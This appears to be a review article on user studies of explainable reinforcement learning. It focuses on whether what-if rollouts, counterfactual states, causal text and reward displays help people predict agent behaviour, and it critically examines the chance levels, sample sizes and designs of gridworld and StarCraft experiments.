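# User studies of what-if rollouts for predicting reinforcement-learning agent behaviour

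## What-if rollouts, rival explanations and what the experiments measure

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards and penalties to train a computer program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of the environment. The policy is usually a neural network that nobody writes by hand, and people can learn very little about what the agent will do next by inspecting the numbers inside it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning therefore build displays to help people predict an agent's behaviour, work out its goals and notice its faults.

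A what-if rollout is a display that shows what the agent would do, and what would follow, if it took a different action or started from a different state. Whether experiments find that this helps people depends a good deal on exactly what participants saw and what the experimenters asked them to do with it.

### An agent on seven squares

In a simple example, a robot starts in square A1 of a small grid and can move only to an adjacent open square. It loses 1 point for every move and a further 5 for stepping into the puddle. Reaching the exit earns it 10 points and ends the run.

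| wall | B2 | C2 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (start) | B1 | C1 (puddle) | D1 (exit) |

After training, the robot goes from A1 to B1, then up and around the puddle through B2, C2 and D2 to the exit. That sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The interesting choice comes in B1, where three moves are open. The agent's Q-value for each is the total future reward it expects from making that move and following its policy afterwards. (Most agents also discount distant rewards a little; this one does not.)

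| Action in B1 | Squares that follow | Moves | Puddle | Exit | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | B2, C2, D2, D1 | −4 | 0 | +10 | 6 |
| Left | A1, B1, B2, C2, D2, D1 | −6 | 0 | +10 | 4 |
| Right | C1, D1 | −2 | −5 | +10 | 3 |

A what-if rollout starts from a saved state s, here B1, with a counterfactual action a′ that the agent did not choose. If a′ is "right", the robot lands in the puddle. The policy then takes over for k steps, and one step is enough here because it leads straight to the exit. The agent is then returned to s to make its own choice, and the two trajectories are shown side by side. The viewer sees a short wet route and a longer dry one, and can infer that the puddle penalty outweighs two extra moves for this agent. The viewer cannot tell by how much, because a penalty of 3 points would produce the same two clips as a penalty of 50.

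The choice of a′ also affects what the viewer learns. If "left" is imposed, the robot steps back to A1, the policy returns it to B1, and it continues exactly as before. The viewer learns only that the agent recovers from one imposed step. Yet a designer might well choose "left" because it has the second-highest Q-value and so seems the most plausible alternative.

### Real behaviour and predicted behaviour

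Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, turned this procedure into a method called COViz. Their agent drives a car on a simulated highway. In every state, the program forces the counterfactual action (by default the second-best one), lets the policy drive on, stores the clip and reloads the saved state. Viewers see the agent's own car and a red rectangle that splits off from it. Amitai and colleagues set k to 7. Fewer steps give the two futures too little time to separate, and more steps give later events too much influence over a display meant to explain one decision.

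A what-if rollout can also change the starting state instead of the agent's actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) run the trained policy, pause it at a random point, and let a separate exploratory policy steer the agent somewhere it rarely goes. The trained policy then takes over again, and the viewer watches a video of what it does from there. Steering the agent to the new state, rather than placing it there, guarantees that the agent could reach it. On the grid, this would mean showing the robot setting out from C1, a square it never visits on its own. Frost and colleagues call these starting points "counterfactual states", but most of the literature uses that name for an altered state in which the agent would choose differently, so theirs are better called new starting states.

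Both methods show real behaviour, in the sense that the policy under study picks every action after the intervention and the simulator computes the consequences. Displays based on a world model instead show an imagined future. A world model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and feeding its predictions back in produces an imagined future of any length. *Look Back* (2026) points out that errors can compound along the way when the environment is more complex than the agent can model. For example, a robot whose world model had wrongly learned that puddles dry up after one step would predict dry ground where there was still a puddle.

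Some agents plan with such a model. Before each move they compare predicted futures in a branching structure called a search tree, which a person can inspect for mistakes. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* for an agent that plays a strategy game. In one prediction, a damaged base regained health, which the rules of the game forbid. An error like that misleads a person who wants to know what will happen, but it is a useful clue for a person who wants to know why the agent plays badly.

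Even an agent without a world model can expect a future that differs from what it will actually do. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proved that Q-values alone cannot in general reveal the future an agent expects, because two different routes can add up to the same Q-value. The paper proposes also learning a "belief map" **H**(s,a) during training, which counts the states and actions that the agent expects to pass through after taking action a in state s. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, then summing the results, gives the Q-value. For "up" in B1, the map holds a 1 for each of the four moves round the puddle, and their rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +9 sum to 6. Yau and colleagues compared these maps with forward simulations for two blackjack agents. One agent, trained on a small fixed set of past games, overestimated how often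 it would go bust when it drew a card, so it stopped drawing early. Its belief map shows this mistaken expectation, while a rollout would show the early stopping that results.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a display that involves no intervention. It searches the agent's training history for a situation similar to the present one and plays the recording. The recording shows real behaviour, but in a different state, and if it dates from early in training, it may come from a policy the agent no longer follows. Users see a possible future, but not the answer to a particular "what if" question.

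Chance events make what-if rollouts harder to interpret. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary forward rollout, which may start from any state, from a strict counterfactual query, which must keep the hidden conditions that produced the observed trajectory. The two coincide on the grid, where nothing is random. On a highway where other cars brake unpredictably, a rollout with fresh randomness shows what might follow a lane change. To show what would have followed a particular lane change, the rollout must keep the randomness in the other drivers' behaviour the same as in the observed trajectory. A viewer who mistakes the first kind of rollout for the second may attribute a difference caused by chance to the agent's choice.

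### The rival explanations

Experimenters compare what-if rollouts with several older kinds of explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) includes most of them. The robot in B1 can illustrate each kind.

- A **saliency map** is a picture that highlights the parts of the input that most influence the agent's choice. Here it would probably light up the puddle. It leaves open whether the puddle attracts or repels the robot, and Milani and colleagues report that the conclusions people draw from such maps are highly subjective.
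- A **strategy summary** is a short set of clips of the agent's real behaviour, chosen to convey its overall policy. One common rule picks states with the largest gap between the best and the worst Q-value. In B1 that gap is 6 − 3 = 3, but in C2, directly above the puddle, it is 8 − 3 = 5, so a one-clip summary would show the robot walking past the puddle and skip the decision in B1.
- **Reward decomposition** splits the expected reward for an action into named sources and draws them as bars. The "moves", "puddle" and "exit" columns in the table of Q-values are a reward decomposition. The designer has to choose the sources before training starts, so the method cannot explain an agent that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way.
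- A **counterfactual state** is an altered version of the current state in which the agent would choose differently: the same grid with the puddle gone, where a robot trained to handle both cases would go right. It is one image or description, with no future shown.
- **Causal text** answers "why?" and "why not?" from a graph of how actions affect the world and, through it, the reward: "The robot did not go right because that leads into the puddle, which lowers its score." Text can also come from a program that imitates human explanations. Milani and colleagues warn against this sort, since it may sound convincing and have no connection to how the agent decided.

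Study participants do not always see the kind of explanation a paper describes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) explains how a world model can generate a counterfactual trajectory, but no participant watched one. Everyone saw a video of the agent failing at a task and four snapshots from it. The treatment group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. Each image shows a counterfactual state, so the results are evidence about counterfactual states rather than trajectories.

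### What participants have to do

The outcome measures in these experiments range from naming a single move to naming the purpose of a whole policy. Any multiple-choice format has a chance level, the score expected from random guessing.

| Measure | Task | Example of a format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Pick the agent's next move | Up, left or right in B1 | 33.3% |
| Continuation | Pick the video that shows how the agent carries on | Frost and colleagues: three videos | 33.3% |
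| Success or failure | Say whether the agent will reach its target | Frost and colleagues: two answers | 50% |
| Goal identification | Pick the goal that the agent was trained to pursue | Towers and colleagues: four goals | 25% |
| Flaw | Name what made the agent fail | Singh and colleagues: four objects combined with four verb phrases | 6.25% |
| Trust | Rate agreement with statements about the agent | Singh and colleagues: eight statements on a 5-point scale | None |

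Participants can score above chance without understanding the agent. If an agent fails from 80% of the test states, a participant who always answers "failure" gets 80% right, although the nominal chance level is 50%. Lam and colleagues' flaw study has no chance level because experts searched freely instead of answering multiple-choice questions.

Trust results need the most careful interpretation because a rating records only how much people trust the agent. Trust calibration is how closely that trust, or people's confidence in their own answers, matches what is warranted. Measuring it requires a second quantity, such as the agent's actual success rate or the participant's actual accuracy. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration task" in which participants watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. Ratings like these can show that people trust one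 agent more than another, but not whether that difference is warranted.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for testing what people can do with an explanation. They object that researchers routinely declare an explanation successful after asking participants whether they found it clear or satisfying, although the answers record opinions and are poor evidence of practical use. The answers may also vary with the wording of a question and with who takes part, which makes results hard to reproduce. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", the capacity of an explanation to change what people do, through observable behaviour suited to a stated goal and audience. The tasks they list for debugging are predicting an agent's next action, goal and sub-goals, and identifying the change to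 a state that would alter its action. Time taken can supplement any of these measures, though it is noisy.

They would still collect ratings, because an explanation that people dislike may go unused, and because comparing ratings with scores shows whether people know when they have understood. That comparison is the strongest argument for their position, because if ratings tracked accuracy, researchers could rely on ratings alone, which are easier to collect. Towers and colleagues later made the comparison for four displays and found that ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

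With objective measures, the explanation may contain the answer, a problem Gyevnar and Towers also describe. A test of next-action prediction cannot be used with an explanation that names the next action. Similarly, a counterfactual state gives the answer to participants who are asked what would have to change for the agent to act differently. What-if rollouts have the same problem. A participant who sees both branches from B1 can read off which way the robot goes, and even the imposed branch alone eliminates one of the three options. The obvious safeguard is to explain the agent in some states and test people in others. Participants then have to generalise, and the result depends on how similar the two sets of states are.

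Gyevnar and Towers recommend a "No Explanation" condition in every study. Unlike a calculated chance level, it shows which questions people can answer from common sense or by always giving the same reply. They add that this condition could include a plain description of the agent's next action, to test whether an elaborate display adds anything to that description.

### How many papers test explanations on people

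Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning report no user study. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022 (24%). According to Towers and colleagues, the 2024 journal version of that survey covers 74 papers, of which 16 include user studies (22%). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), with a cut-off at 2024, counts 55 of 238 (23%). The surveys cover some of the same papers, so the three shares are not independent, but they give no sign that user studies are becoming more common. Saulières also gives 55 of 238 as the number of papers that compare their method with another explanation method, which may be a coincidence or a slip in one of the two numbers.

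User studies seem rarer in explainable AI as a whole, though estimates vary with the counting method. *Position* (2026) reports user studies in 11% of explainability papers, but its survey leaves out human-computer interaction venues, where such studies are more common. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports about 0.7%, based on a search of titles and abstracts for terms like "user evaluation", which would miss studies mentioned only in a paper's body. The figures for reinforcement learning come from surveys of selected papers, so they are not strictly comparable with either estimate.

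### Designs and margins of error

Experimenters can assign displays to people in two ways. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one display, and the experimenters compare groups. Singh and colleagues had 33 people in their control group and 37 in their treatment group, and *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divided 81 participants between kinds of explanation. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every display. Towers and colleagues showed each of 100 people all four of their displays in random order. The robot-arm experiment in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) had each person teach the arm under three conditions: with no feedback, after watching its current policy run, and after reading a sentence that named what it had misunderstood.

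The within-subjects design compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability cancel out and the study needs fewer people. However, participants carry over what they learn from one display to the next. Someone who has watched a video of an agent hunting ghosts may read the next saliency map with that behaviour in mind. Random order spreads this effect evenly across the displays but doesn't remove it.

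A percentage from a small sample is uncertain. For a proportion p of correct answers among n independent answers, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the observed one. Suppose 50 people each answer one question about the robot in B1, and 24 of them (48%) get it right. The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52/50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points, so the plausible range is 34% to 62%, just above the chance level of 33.3%. Suppose a second group of 50, with a different display, scores 60%. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about 10 points, so the 12-point gap could easily be luck. Many of the experiments on explanations are about this size. When one of them finds "no significant difference", this often means that the sample was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

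The formula assumes independent answers, but most studies ask each person several questions, and a person who has misread the display will tend to get all of them wrong. If the same 50 people answer four questions each, setting n at 200 halves the standard error to 3.5 points, which is too low. A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With m = 4 and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers are equivalent to 105 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.9 points. Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers per display from their 100 participants. Depending on the correlation, those are equivalent to between 100 and 400 independent answers, so a display would have to score above roughly 29% in the best case, or 34% in the worst, to show with confidence that it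 beat the 25% expected from guessing.

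## Gridworld experiments on predicting what an agent will do

A person who has watched an agent in one part of a maze may have little idea what it will do in another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a small gridworld in which several policies behave alike during training, because each walks from the usual start to a goal that never moves. When the layout changes, a robust policy still finds the goal, while a policy that has memorised one route gets stuck if it starts somewhere else. A policy that has learned the wrong goal, such as "go to the top corner" instead of "go to the exit", walks to the corner just as competently after the exit has moved.

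A viewer cannot tell which of these policies the agent is following from clips that begin at the usual start, however many they watch. A what-if rollout from a new square would reveal the memorised route, but not the wrong goal while the exit is still in the top corner. In principle, this is a good reason to show people rollouts from unfamiliar states. Frost and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this works in practice, and their results are weak.

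### Rollouts from rooms the agent does not normally visit

The environment has four rooms connected by doors. The agent learned to reach a goal when starting in the top-left room, and participants had to predict what it would do when it started elsewhere.

The exploration policy, which steers the agent to a new starting state before each rollout, determines which situations viewers see. Ideally, the rollouts would start from the same mix of states that the agent will face at test time. If actions still have the same effects, the videos will resemble the agent's future behaviour, because the same policy produces both. Nobody knows the future mix, so Frost and colleagues treat every reachable state as equally likely. A developer who expects only small changes could restrict exploration to states near the familiar ones.

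The method cannot cover every change between training and test. Frost and colleagues discuss five.

| Change at test time | Should rollouts help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts somewhere it could have walked to in training | Yes | A rollout can begin in the same place |
| The agent starts somewhere sealed off in training | No | The exploration policy cannot get there |
| A piece of wall disappears | Yes, if the agent hardly registers the change | It will act as if the wall were still there |
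| Actions have different effects everywhere | No | The same start leads to a different trajectory |
| Actions have different effects in a few places | Partly | Viewers cannot foresee the odd effect, but can predict what the agent does after it |

The experiment tested only the change in the first row. The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each watched ten clips and answered ten questions. One group saw random clips of the agent starting in its usual room. A second group saw clips from the same room that contained "critical states", where the policy most strongly favours one action. Other researchers had proposed using critical states to establish appropriate trust. The third group saw what-if rollouts.

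| Clips | Chose the true continuation (chance 33.3%) | People | Predicted success or failure (chance 50%) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
| What-if rollouts | 36.4% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

In the continuation task, participants saw the agent in a room where it does badly, then watched three videos of what might come next. One video showed the agent's real policy. The other two showed policies that Frost and colleagues designed by hand, one that always reaches the goal and one that fails in a visibly different way from the agent.

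Random guessing would score about 33%, so a score of 4% means that participants shared a wrong belief, probably that the agent would succeed. People in the random and critical groups had watched an agent that typically succeeds, and one of the wrong answers in the quiz was always a video of an agent succeeding. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Much of the gap between 4% and 36.4% is therefore probably due to ordinary clips misleading people in this particular quiz. If both wrong videos had shown failures, the two comparison groups might have scored close to chance, and the advantage of rollouts could have been much smaller.

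The rollout group scored 3 percentage points above chance, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. With ten people answering ten questions each, the standard error is about 5 points if all 100 answers are independent, and about 15 if each person's answers are all right or all wrong together. The group's advantage over the other two groups did reach statistical significance in a one-sided test.

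A stricter benchmark than chance is the score of someone who has learned only that the agent fails from the new room. That person could rule out the successful video and guess between the other two, scoring 50% whenever the true continuation was a failure, as it typically was. The rollout group scored lower, at 36.4%. Participants would get that score if they expected failure in about 73% of their answers and success in the rest, though other combinations fit too. The result is disappointing because several of the rollout clips started from the same room as the questions, so participants needed only to recognise behaviour they had just watched, not to extrapolate.

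The success-or-failure task used two policies, one that succeeds only from the top-left room and one that succeeds only from the bottom-right. Participants predicted the outcome from each of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly, each policy failed in three rooms out of four, and anyone who always answered "failure" would have scored 75%. All three groups scored below 75%. The rollout group scored 6 points higher than the random group, but the difference was not significant. The standard error of that difference is nearly 5 points even if every answer is independent, and about 9 if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of 10 points.

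The exploration policy and the small environment both favoured rollouts, so the results might not fully carry over to other settings. Frost and colleagues wrote the policy by hand instead of training one, so that they could test whether diverse clips help people without also testing whether an algorithm can find diverse states. The policy picks a reachable square at random and walks to it. Ten clips spread over four rooms come to two or three per room, but in an environment with forty rooms most would get none, and a learned exploration policy might never reach some of them.

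The crowdworkers' assumptions probably made the task harder. Besides expecting the agent to succeed everywhere, some expected the policy to be deterministic, and a viewer looking for an exact repeat of an earlier clip may reject the right video. Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers, who would have time to get used to the interface and to how policies typically behave. Developers might well learn more from the rollouts, but ordinary clips would also mislead them less, because they would know that agents often fail outside their training conditions. It is therefore unclear whether the gap between the displays would grow or shrink.

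### How people extrapolate from examples

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) studied how people reason from examples of an agent's behaviour to predictions. Participants saw a 9×9 grid of coloured tiles, with arrows on 24 of them showing which way the agent would move. They then predicted its move on nine other tiles. The agent's rewards depended only on the colours, each of which carried a different reward. The arrows were a static summary of the agent's strategy, and participants saw no rollout from a new state.

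The researchers chose the arrows in two ways. One suits a viewer who copies the agent's action from similar tiles, and the other suits a viewer who infers the agent's goal and then plans a route to it. Average accuracy was about the same for both, at 38% and 37%, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy differed more by how people said they had reasoned. The 20 participants who described inferring a goal ("always working towards a blue square", as one put it) averaged 66%, while the 11 who described copying averaged 27%. This doesn't prove that the strategy caused the better scores, because most descriptions were too vague to classify and people who infer a goal may be more careful. A program that inferred the rewards from the arrows designed for that purpose predicted all nine test tiles correctly, so those arrows did contain enough information.

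A second task used a simulator of HIV treatment, with the disease and drugs disguised. Participants saw bar charts of a patient's blood markers and predicted which drugs the agent would give. Most (78%) described copying from similar charts, and only one person reasoned about what the treatment was for. Participants were 45% accurate with examples chosen to suit copying and 33% accurate with the other set, while guessing would give 25%. Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy when a domain is unfamiliar. If so, the best examples depend on the audience as well as the agent.

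Neither habit is reliable in new states. Copying gives no guidance in a room that no clip has shown. Inferring a goal works only if the agent keeps pursuing that goal when its surroundings change, so a viewer who assumes that a route-memorising policy has a goal will predict success in states where the policy gets stuck. The random-clip group in the four-room experiment seems to have made roughly this mistake. Their inference was reasonable given what they had seen, so a display meant to help people predict behaviour in unfamiliar states has to include evidence from outside the usual ones.

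### Counterfactual states that the agent can reach

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, also use trajectories the agent did not take, but as a means of finding a counterfactual state to show. The user asks why the agent did not choose some action a′ in the present state x. The program grows a search tree of action sequences from x and looks for a state in which the agent would choose a′. It scores each sequence A with a loss:

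L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would take those actions, which the program estimates from the Q-values. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ on arrival. The program estimates this probability by replaying the sequence several times (ten in the experiments), because chance events can change the outcome. α, β and γ are the weights. The program discards states in which the agent would not choose a′ and shows the remaining state with the lowest loss.

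A user might ask why the robot in B1 did not go right. One move up, in B2, it does go right. Reaching B2 takes one action, which has a probability of 0.84 given the Q-values of 6, 4 and 3, so F is 0.16. S is 0 because nothing on this grid is random. The search would therefore offer B2. A method that edits the picture might remove the puddle instead, although no sequence of moves can do that. Gajcin and Dusparic regard such unreachable states as a flaw, and they are one for a user who wants advice on what to do next. But the grid without the puddle might be more informative for a user who wants to predict the robot, because it shows what the robot was avoiding, while B2 shows only another place where it goes right.

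The user study used a 5×5 board where the agent has to shoot a dragon and can chop down trees and walls that block its line of fire. Such simple settings are typical of the field. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations for reinforcement-learning agents as so far limited to simplified environments like gridworlds and Atari games. Participants studied ten states for each of two agents. With each state they saw the agent's action and two counterfactual states, one in which it would chop and one in which it would shoot. They saw only still pictures, not the trajectories the program had searched. They then predicted each agent's action in ten new states without seeing any explanations.

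After attention checks, 63 people remained in the RACCER group and 58 in a group that saw counterfactual states from GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to generate altered states. The RACCER group predicted 76.2% of actions correctly and the other group 70.9%, a difference of about one right answer in 20. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.0185).

Reachability may not have produced the gain. In a separate test without participants, Gajcin and Dusparic checked whether the agent would take the action given for each counterfactual state in this game. It did in all of RACCER's states but only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's. They screened the study material for states that break the game's rules, but this would not remove legal states labelled with the wrong action. Participants in the comparison group may therefore have learned from examples that were often wrong.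 If so, the study shows that accurate explanations help more than partly false ones.

The study also had no group without explanations. It is easy to guess that an agent with a clear line to the dragon will shoot, so a score of 71% could come largely from knowing the rules. The new states were also not very different from the studied ones, because Gajcin and Dusparic picked 20 informative states per agent and randomly split them into ten for study and ten for testing. Unlike participants in the four-room experiment, these participants never had to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar part of the game. The much higher scores here are therefore not evidence that counterfactual states work better than what-if rollouts.

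Better prediction did not bring a better understanding of how the agents differed. One agent chopped through walls to finish quickly, even though this lost many points, and the other went around them to save points. When asked to choose the right agent for a user who wanted either to save points or to finish quickly, the RACCER group was correct 53% of the time and the comparison group 59%. The difference was not significant, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

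### A rollout summarised in a sentence

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that computes a what-if rollout and explains it to the user. Alongside the agent, the researchers train a separate model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. Each predictor learns only from the size of its source's rewards and estimates how strongly that source influences each state. When a user asks why the agent did not go down, the system generates the agent's own trajectory and one that starts with "down". It averages each influence along both trajectories, then fills in a template to say that going down leads through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer".

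Participants read this sentence next to a map that marked the rejected path with red stars. They saw a still trace of the rollout and an interpretation of it, but no video.

In each of three episodes, the 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some of the coloured shapes on the map were dangerous, but participants weren't told which. In the first episode, the software waited for each participant's prediction and then made the shapes on that side dangerous, so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. The same shapes stayed dangerous in the other two episodes, which provided the scores. After each prediction, participants saw the right answer, and all but one group also saw an explanation.

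| What participants saw after answering | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about influences, with the rejected path marked | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each path, with both paths marked | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap of Q-values across the map | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Right answer only | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Guessing would get both episodes right 25% of the time. Participants given the sentence did significantly better than those given only the right answer. They also did better than those given the other two explanations, but not significantly. Judging from the percentages, each group had only 19 to 21 people, so the lack of significance is not surprising.

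The group that saw average Q-values also saw where the rejected path would have led. It scored 12 points above the group with no explanation, and the group that read the sentence scored another 19 points higher. The groups were too small for either difference to be secure, but the pattern suggests that a drawing of the alternative path may do little for people who cannot tell what is wrong with it. The sentence was a good explanation because it named the dangerous colour, the one fact that participants needed and could apply to any new map, but this also made the experiment an easy test of it.

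The same team then tested 96 people in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which their agent looks for a diamond. They replaced most of the game's pictures so that players could not rely on experience. Trees became rocks, zombies became ducks and the diamond became an electric torch. The explanations were longer sentences listing what the agent would do next after its actual choice and what it would have had to deal with after the alternative. Accuracy rose from 41% before these explanations to 72% after them. It stayed at 28% in a group that saw the agent's value for each option, and went from 38% to 34% in a group that saw only the right answer.

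This is a large effect, but the explanation nearly contained the answer. It listed the agent's next priorities, and the question was about the agent's next action or the option it would avoid. The researchers argue that participants did not simply copy the explanation, since only 43% of the answers in that group relied on it alone. That figure shows that many people added their own reasoning, but not how well they would have done in a situation the explanation did not describe.

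### Predictions with the whole policy in view

In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) showed participants the agent's entire policy, whereas the displays above show only part of one. They presented the policy as a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about the agent's position and any obstacles beside it. The tree stayed on screen while participants predicted the agent's next move in a 20×20 maze. The agent had five possible actions, including staying put, so guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

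The experiment compared a complete tree, in which every branch ends in an action, with a contrastive tree, which gives an action only where the agent differs from a player called "Alice" and labels the other branches "same as Alice". Participants had memorised Alice's simple rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if blocked. The contrastive tree might be expected to do well because people often explain things by contrast with what the listener expects, and because it can be much smaller than a complete tree.

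The contrastive tree never did significantly better than the complete tree. People were faster with the complete tree whenever the contrastive tree was large, and rated the complete tree as easier whenever it was small. The contrastive tree saved no time even when it was the smaller of the two. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% with complete trees and from 72% to 92% with contrastive ones, with no significant differences. Forgetting Alice's rule does not seem to be the reason, since 98% of participants applied it correctly when asked to halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping a second policy in mind takes effort.

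A what-if rollout also requires people to compare, and may have a similar drawback. But the analogy is loose, because Alice is a different policy that the viewer already knows, and participants saw nothing of what would happen next, whereas a rollout shows the consequences of a different action or starting point under the same policy. The policies in this study were also randomly generated rules with no goal, so nobody could have predicted them by working one out.

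People given a complete and correct description of the policy still got 10% to 17% of the answers wrong, even after the researchers had excluded 36 of 87 participants for failing practice questions. Some errors in any prediction study will come from carelessness or misreading the display, so a perfect score is not a realistic benchmark even for an ideal explanation.

More recent designs also keep the explanation in view. In *ReShap*, participants see Atari game states alongside an interpretable policy and work out by hand which action the policy would produce, which tests whether they can follow its rules. The interpretable policy is a substitute for the original neural network, so someone who applies it perfectly will still mispredict the original agent wherever their actions differ.

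*CausalXRL* (2026) tests a longer forecast. Participants look at the board of a strategy game and choose which of eight building plans the agent will follow to counter its enemy, so the chance level is 12.5%. The experimental group sees a diagram of local causes and effects. Instead of the diagram, the control group can look back through earlier states of the game. Any difference between the groups would therefore combine the benefit of the diagram with the disadvantage of not having the game's history. Separating the two effects would require a third group with access to both the diagram and the history.

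## StarCraft experiments on prediction with causal text, saliency maps and reward bars

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and raise armies to destroy each other. Many moves help only much later, so a person who wants to predict an agent has to work out what it is preparing for. The experiments below tested whether explanations help with this, in StarCraft II or a simpler game of the same kind. Participants saw sentences, highlighted maps or bars, but no rollouts. The best of the sentences raised the share of correct predictions by 15 to 22 percentage points over video alone. A rollout takes longer to watch than a sentence takes to read, so it would have to improve predictions at least as much to be worth showing.

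### Why the agent did not build barracks

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, trained an agent on a simplified version of StarCraft with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack. Nine variables describe the state, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers. Two of the others count the enemy units and buildings destroyed, for which the agent is rewarded.

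The explanations come from a causal graph, which the researchers drew by hand. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second when the agent takes a particular action. For example, arrows labelled "train soldiers" run from depots and barracks to soldiers. While the agent trains, the program records every state, action, reward and next state, and fits regression equations to these records to learn the size of each effect. One equation uses the number of workers to predict the number of depots after the action "build a supply depot", and the program updates it only with records of that action.

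Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. It builds a depot, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The program answers in four steps:

1. It follows the arrows from the chosen action to the reward: depots, then soldiers, then destroyed units and buildings.
2. It does the same for the rejected action: barracks, then soldiers, then destroyed units and buildings.
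3. It uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the right choice. Here they are the same as the present state, but with 3 depots.
4. It keeps only the difference (1 depot against 3) and fills in a template: building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The last step removes the numbers, so the user learns that the agent's goal is to have more depots, but not that it should switch to barracks once it has three. Knowing when it should switch would be more useful for predicting what the agent does.

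The equations also describe the game, not the policy, so the text explains why a move would be good, which may not be why the agent made it. The two reasons should match if the agent plays sensibly. When Madumal and colleagues used a program to predict agents' moves from the equations, it was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker. The text was therefore probably a fair guide to the agent in the user study, but it might not be for other agents.

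The study had 120 participants from Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of four groups. They watched five short clips of the agent playing. Those in the explanation groups could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked, and each answer came with a diagram of the relevant part of the graph. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A right answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing.

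| What participants saw | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal text | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal text with finer-grained actions | 10.20 | 63% |
| Text naming a variable that the action tends to increase | 8.97 | 56% |
| Video only | 8.53 | 53% |

Answering "I don't know" to every question would score 8, so people who had only watched the video learned very little that helped them. Each question seems to have had three options, including "I don't know". If so, guessing between the other two would get 50% right.

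Participants predicted significantly better with causal text than with video alone (p = 0.006) or the simpler text (p = 0.034). The finer-grained version did not significantly beat either. The advantage of causal text over video plausibly lies between 3 and 27 percentage points, so the study establishes a benefit but does not measure its size precisely. In half of the test clips, participants could reuse a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers. In the other half they had to combine chains, and they did only slightly worse, which suggests that they had learned something general about the agent.

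Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Causal text scored significantly higher than the simpler text for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but not for how well people felt they understood. It scored significantly higher than video alone only for sufficient detail. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the agent was not trustworthy, an explanation that raised trust would have been misleading.

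### Text that names a later action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, adds to the explanation text a future or "distal" action that the present one makes possible. In a preliminary study for this version, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of what StarCraft agents were doing. They often mentioned such future actions, for example that an agent was building barracks in order to train soldiers later.

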